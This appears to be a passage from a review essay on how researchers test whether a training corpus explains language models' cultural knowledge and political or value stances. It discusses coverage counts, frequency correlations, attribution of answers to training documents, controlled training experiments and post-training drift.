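Researchers have four ways to test whether the make-up of a corpus explains how a model behaves. They can check whether relevant text exists in the corpus, correlate the amount of such text with the model's scores, trace the model's answers to training documents, or train models that differ only in their data. Each method gives stronger evidence than the one before it but is more expensive, so the strongest evidence covers the fewest models and topics.

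### Coverage of text and tests

Al Ghussin and colleagues placed their corpus and 277 cultural benchmarks on the same grid of 14 cultural categories and 19 world regions. All 266 cells meet the study's threshold of at least 50 documents in FineWeb or FineWeb-2, but no benchmark targets 56 of them (21%). The Caribbean has no benchmark for 11 of the 14 categories, and Central America has none for 10. Social context and communicative goals each lack a benchmark in 10 regions.

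Fifty documents is a very low threshold, and the amount of text varies between regions by a factor of more than 100. The comparison is more informative for single locales, where gaps of both kinds appear.

| Cell for one locale and category | Share of cells | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text and a benchmark | 26.5% | British English, 6 categories |
| Text but no benchmark | 63.9% | British English, the other 8 categories |
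| A benchmark but little text | 1.9% | Dzongkha in Bhutan, 6 categories |
| Neither | 7.7% | Chichewa in Malawi, all 14 categories |

The threshold of 50 documents per category explains some of the gaps. The Malawian locale has only 546 Chichewa documents, or 39 per category if spread evenly, so it was unlikely to reach 50 in any category. Other gaps are not due to a shortage of text. Bosnian in Bosnia has 3.0 million documents but no benchmark aimed at the locale.

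An earlier version of this comparison found regions with neither text nor tests, including the whole Caribbean column. Al Ghussin and colleagues have since corrected it. Their sample had contained only about one fiftieth of the English text, so a cell with 2,000 English documents would have shown 40 and missed the threshold. The full collection has 46 to 56 times as much English text for these regions as the sample did, but the same amount in their other main languages. The correction therefore comes entirely from English pages with a Caribbean or similar label. Some of those labels may be wrong, since companies elsewhere buy Caribbean domain endings such as .vc.

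Coverage is more useful for ruling out explanations of a model's behavior than for confirming them. If a corpus has millions of Bosnian pages, a total absence of Bosnian text can't explain a model's poor answers about Bosnia. But the presence of that text doesn't show that the model learned from it. Most cells in the table have no benchmark score, so we can't test whether the corpus explains the model's performance there.

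### Country counts and geographic knowledge

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, looked for a correlation between how often a model's training text mentions a country and how accurately the model locates places there. They gave each model the question "Where is X in the world?" for 39,504 place names and recorded its internal representation of each name, which is a long list of numbers. They fitted a linear formula that predicts latitude and longitude from those numbers, and tested it on the 20% of places they had held back. A small error means that the representation contains information about where the place is.

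The study counted exact matches of country names in 3.5 million documents from the Pile, an open corpus, and compared the counts with the errors of Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile. Errors tended to be smaller for places in countries mentioned more often, but the correlation was mild, and for the smallest model it wasn't statistically significant. A place's population didn't correlate with the error, even though a country's population correlates at 0.52 with how often its name appears.

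A mild correlation is about what this method could be expected to find, because it gives every town in a country the same count. Godey and colleagues avoided counting mentions of each town because of names like Fully, a Swiss town that would match every use of the English word "fully". Errors were also larger further south, where countries tend to have fewer mentions, so the correlation can't separate the effect of the text from the effects of other factors that vary with latitude.

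They also found that larger models had smaller errors on every continent but a higher Gini index across countries, and concluded that scale can amplify geographic bias. Suppose the average error falls from 1,000 to 200 kilometers in one country and from 2,000 to 800 in another. Both errors have shrunk, but the second has gone from twice the first to four times the first. This counts as more bias if the auditor cares about the relative gap between the countries, but not if the auditor cares about how well the model serves the second country.

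### Frequent words with other meanings

More mentions in the training text don't always help a model. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, extended the CAMeL list of Arab and Western entities to 58,086 items in both Arabic and English. They inserted the items into real social media posts and asked models to pick out the dish, place or name. They translated the posts by hand, so the Arabic and English versions test the same items in the same contexts. The table shows the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.3-70B.

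| Type of item | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Men's names | 75.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Sports clubs | 68.6% | 79.0% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| Food | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |

In Arabic, the model did much worse on Arab places and women's names than on Western ones, but in English it did almost equally well on both. If the only problem were a lack of text about the Arab world, its results should have been better in Arabic than in English.

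Naous and Xu then counted how often each item occurs in mC4, a multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl. Models did best on items with roughly 1,000 to 100,000 occurrences. They did worse on items with fewer than ten and on items with more than a million, and the drop for the most frequent items was much steeper in Arabic than in English. Many of these very frequent items are also ordinary Arabic words, such as "makloube", a rice dish whose name also means "flipped". Among frequent place names, models of every size did worse on those with another meaning than on those without one. This comparison is the strongest part of the argument, because both groups of names are frequent and differ mainly in how many meanings they have.

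Suppose a word that can be either an adjective or the name of a dish occurs 2 million times in the training text, and 1% of those occurrences refer to the dish. Those 20,000 examples should be enough to learn from, but the other 1.98 million train the model to read the word as an adjective. Naous and Xu identify two related causes of difficulty. Some Arab names look like words in Farsi, Urdu and other languages that use the Arabic script. Models also perform worse when the tokenizer keeps a name as a single token instead of splitting it, which happens more often with larger Arabic vocabularies.

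The counts are approximate because mC4 is a stand-in for the models' unpublished corpora. Still, an auditor who correlates Arabic word counts with scores could find that more text appears to lower them. The auditor could first link a sample of the occurrences to a knowledge base to see how many refer to the dish.

### Tracing answers to documents

Tracing starts from what the model wrote and looks for training documents it could have learned that from. The most detailed attempt for culture is MEMOed, a method Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) applied to OLMo-7B in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*. OLMo-7B is open, and its training text, the Dolma corpus, is searchable. The researchers had the model complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Egyptian. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" 300 times for each of 110 cultures, with a similar sentence for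 clothing. A second model then extracted the dishes and garments from the answers.

MEMOed first decides which documents link an item to a culture. It measures how much the culture stands out in a document with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = log₂(a / (b + ε))

Here a is the number of mentions of the target culture, b is the number of mentions of all other cultures, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A document links the item to the culture in either of two cases:

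- The ratio is at least 0, and the item and the culture occur within 2,048 tokens of each other, which is the most text the model could process at once.
- The ratio is between −1 and 0, and they occur within two sentences of each other.

Suppose a document mentions koshari and refers to Egypt or Egyptians six times and to other cultures twice. Ignoring ε, the log ratio is log₂(6/2), or about 1.6. The document therefore counts if koshari and Egypt are within 2,048 tokens of each other. The table compares it with two other documents.

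| Mentions of Egypt | Mentions of other cultures | SNR | Largest distance allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1.6 | 2,048 tokens |
| 3 | 4 | −0.4 | Two sentences |
| 1 | 4 | −2.0 | Never counts |

MEMOed next calculates a contribution score for each culture for which the model named the item. The score is the number of documents that link the item to that culture divided by the number that mention the item at all. If 1,000 documents mention koshari and 400 of them link it to Egypt, Egypt's score is 0.4. MEMOed then calculates how many standard deviations each culture's score is above the average for these cultures (its z-score), and counts the association as "memorised" if the z-score is at least 2.6. If the model named koshari for 20 cultures and the other 19 each have a score of 0.01, the average is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.085, so Egypt's z-score is about 4.4 and koshari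 counts as memorised for Egypt.

For items that the model named for five cultures or fewer, MEMOed instead picks the culture with the highest score, if that score is above 1/110. An item named for six or seven cultures can never count as memorised, because the largest possible z-score among n values is √(n − 1), which is 2.2 for six cultures and 2.4 for seven, both below the threshold of 2.6. The threshold also makes it harder for shared dishes to count. If two cultures have equally strong links to a dish and the others have none, the model has to name the dish for about 16 cultures before either can reach the threshold.

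Li and colleagues found 2,370 different food items in the answers, and 46% of them had a memorised association with some culture. For clothing, the figure was 26% of 1,002 items. Each item counts once in these percentages, however often the model named it. The corresponding shares of the answers are very different.

| What the answers named | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| An item memorised for the culture in the prompt | 4% | 1% |
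| An item memorised for another culture, such as a kimono for a Korean | 11% | 4% |
| A vaguer version of another item, such as a robe instead of a kimono | 5% | 3% |
| An item named for at least half of all cultures, such as chicken or jeans | 79% | 91% |

The model therefore had many specific associations but seldom used them, and mostly gave generic answers. The share of memorised items differed widely between cultures, at 42% of the food answers for Mexico and none for Trinidad. Cultures with more documents in the corpus had more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Their items also appeared more often in answers about other cultures.

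To check the labels, Li and colleagues asked 257 people from eight cultures, all living in the United States, whether items were emblematic of their culture. The labels matched these judgements well for clothing (an F1 score of 0.845) and less well for food (0.670). Some mismatches are reasonable, since an item can be common in a culture without being emblematic of it. For example, MEMOed linked business suits to Japan.

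MEMOed's method doesn't fully justify the word "memorised". MEMOed finds a strong link between koshari and Egypt in the corpus, and that the model named koshari for Egyptians, but it doesn't show that the model would have answered differently without the documents that link them. It also examines only the items that the model named. If hundreds of other Egyptian dishes have equally strong links in the corpus but never appear in the answers, a strong link isn't enough to explain why koshari does. Running the same test on dishes drawn from the corpus would show how often strongly linked dishes appear in the answers.

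### Training with and without country labels

Training two models that differ in only one respect removes most of these doubts. In MAPLE, Mukherjee and colleagues trained models from scratch on the same English news, with the same design and the same 41.9 billion tokens. They put each article's web address, country and continent before its text for only some of the models.

The models were tested on 1,700 questions whose answer depends on the country, such as which department publishes the census. Each question came with two countries and the correct answer for each. If the countries are India and Sri Lanka, for example, a model switches if it ranks Sri Lanka's answer above India's when the prompt names Sri Lanka, and India's above Sri Lanka's when the prompt names India. The table shows how often models switched when the prompt named the country.

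| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.04% | 7.78% | 1.74 points |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.36% | 24.13% | 2.77 points |

Both columns used the same prompts, so the labels in the training text are the only planned difference between them. The gain at 3 billion parameters is about 47 of the 1,700 questions. Mukherjee and colleagues trained each model only once, so part of a gain this small could come from chance variation between training runs. Tripling the size of the model added far more, 15 points even without labels in training.

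When a 1-billion-parameter model received only some of the labels, the web address alone gave nearly all the improvement in predicting news text. Country and continent names added little. About 43% of the addresses contain a country code, and the rest may still identify a newspaper. Developers who strip addresses before training therefore discard a useful signal.

These comparisons vary only the labels. To test what happens when a corpus lacks a region, Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on text from three of the four continents in their data (Africa, America, Asia and Europe) and tested them on news from all four. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Leaving out any continent raised perplexity on news from that continent and on the combined test, and adding labels didn't make up for the loss. Leaving out America did the least damage, perhaps because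 American news overlaps with news from elsewhere. When they grouped the test articles by similarity, the groups mixed articles from different continents.

This is the most direct evidence that the geographic mix of a corpus affects a model, because the researchers changed the mix themselves. But predicting the next word of a Nigerian news story is a very different task from answering questions as Nigerians would.

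### Controlled tests that include values

Tracing and controlled training have mostly been used to test facts and associations, such as census departments and dishes, but in MAPLE, Mukherjee and colleagues also tested their models on questions from value surveys. At 3 billion parameters, the labelled model scored 8.4 points higher on GlobalOpinionQA than the unlabelled one, but it did no better on WorldValuesBench. At 1 billion parameters, the gain on GlobalOpinionQA was only 1.3 points.

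However, these tests compare a model that had labels both in training and in the prompt with a model that had neither, so they don't isolate the effect of training. The whole gain could come from naming the country in the prompt, which usually brings a model's survey answers closer to that country's anyway. In the switching test, most of the effect came from the label in the prompt.

They also placed the models on the World Values Survey's cultural map while asking them to answer for 15 countries. The average distance to the right country fell from 6.91 to 1.42 for the smaller model and from 5.79 to 2.61 for the larger one. The labelled models' answers were, on average, near the middle of the map, and the requested country was seldom among the three closest. Moving from far outside the map to its center reduces the distance to every country, so the smaller distances don't show that the models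 can distinguish between countries.

In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran controlled tests of post-training that covered values as well as knowledge and norms. They fine-tuned three models on Arabic, Chinese and Japanese datasets and measured features of each dataset, such as how varied its vocabulary was and how similar its examples were in meaning. They then built subsets of equal size that were high in these features, low in them, or chosen at random. Some of the high or low subsets beat the random ones, but the features that helped differed between languages and models.

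The test covers how texts are written rather than where they come from, so it can't show whether Egyptian text makes a model more Egyptian. Its correlations for complete datasets are also weak evidence, because with 9 to 13 datasets per language and more than 100 combinations of feature, model and benchmark for Arabic alone, several strong correlations should appear by chance. The comparisons with random subsets are more convincing.

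### The case for post-training as the source of values

Experiments that save copies of a model during post-training show that its expressed values change quickly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) put Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models that had only been pretrained through the two usual stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. At regular intervals they asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed. People agreed with its labels in 92% of 100 cases.

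The fine-tuning data made a large difference to the model's answers. On immigration, training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, with most of the rise in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a machine-written dataset, left the share of neutral answers almost unchanged and raised support by 15 points. Neither dataset was meant to teach values, but their examples lean the same way as the trained models, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples are neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples are supportive.

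Preference optimisation with two popular datasets changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which is fair for most of their results, but one algorithm raised support on climate change by 27 points, more than Alpaca had raised support on immigration. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, because the better and worse answers in these datasets usually take the same position and differ in style. When they trained on 9,453 pairs of answers they had written with opposite positions, the DPO algorithm raised support for immigration by 53 points. Another algorithm, PPO, hardly changed it, probably because PPO penalises moving the model away from its starting point.

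This is good causal evidence that fine-tuning data affects the positions a model expresses. It provides little evidence about pretraining, which Bhatia and colleagues held fixed and left to future work. Much of the change from WildChat may also come from the model learning to decline questions, since WildChat's answers come from an older ChatGPT model that often gave neutral refusals. Learning to decline a question doesn't necessarily change what the model would say if it answered.

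Czolgowski and Iyasele changed survey answers with even less data. They fine-tuned Bielik, the Polish model in their study, on fewer than 1,200 examples drawn from the five demographic groups it matched worst. The training took under 15 minutes on one processor and reduced the mismatch by 16.8%. But the worst-matched groups were now elderly Chinese people instead of elderly Americans, so the training had partly moved the error from one country to another. Being able to change a model's answers easily also doesn't show where the original answers came from.

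### The case for pretraining

Evidence for pretraining comes from comparing positions in the text with positions in the model. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training data of three open model families and classified their positions on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. They scored each issue as

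stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents in support and O is the number opposed. With 300 in support and 100 opposed, the stance is 200/400 = 0.5. They scored the models on the same issues with 239 statements from European voting advice websites, asking each in 72 versions and 30 times per version.

Stances in the data and in the models correlated at 0.88 on average. For OLMo 3, the only family with open data for every stage, the correlation was already 0.91 to 0.92 before post-training and rose to 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between data and model is already present during pretraining, but stress that correlation doesn't establish causation.

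That conclusion rests on a correlation over only eight issues. For the Pythia family, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant. A larger problem is that the datasets all lean the same way. The four pretraining datasets have an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so OLMo 3 would probably match another model's corpus about as well as its own. A high correlation therefore can't show that a model's positions came from one particular dataset.

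Czolgowski and Iyasele cite research by David Rozado that seems to contradict this. He found that pretrained models were fairly neutral and that political preferences appeared only with fine-tuning. But pretrained models often give inconsistent answers and fail to follow instructions, which pulls their average towards neutral. Ceron and colleagues also found weak stances in their pretrained models, though mostly in the same direction as after fine-tuning.

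### How the two findings fit together

A correlation between a model's positions before and after post-training measures how similar the pattern across issues is, but ignores how strong the positions are. For example, if a pretrained model has positions of 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1 on three issues and post-training changes them to 0.5, 1.0 and −0.5, the correlation is perfect even though every position is five times as strong. Pretraining could therefore set the general direction of a model's positions while post-training determines how firmly it expresses them, or whether it takes a position at all.

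The causal evidence is stronger for post-training, because Bhatia and colleagues changed the data and observed the result. But that doesn't show that pretraining matters less. Comparisons between finished models, such as the one by Negru and colleagues, can't show which stage matters more either, because American and Chinese developers may use different data at both stages.

Neither side has tested national values directly. Both main studies used English text and political issues rather than survey questions about family or religion.

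Separating the effects of pretraining and post-training would take an experiment that varies both. A researcher could pretrain one small model on an ordinary corpus and another on a corpus of the same size with more Egyptian text, then give one copy of each model ordinary post-training and post-train a second copy on examples written by Egyptians. The made-up results below show how far each model's answers are from Egyptians' survey answers.

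| | Ordinary post-training | Egyptian post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| More Egyptian text | 0.31 | 0.22 |

In this example, Egyptian post-training reduces the distance by 0.08 or 0.09, and the extra Egyptian text reduces it by 0.03 or 0.04. The researcher would have to train each version several times, because if repeated runs differ by 0.03, the apparent effect of the corpus could be due to chance. The researcher would also have to give all four models the same prompts, both with and without Egypt named, because the extra text might change the answers to only one kind.
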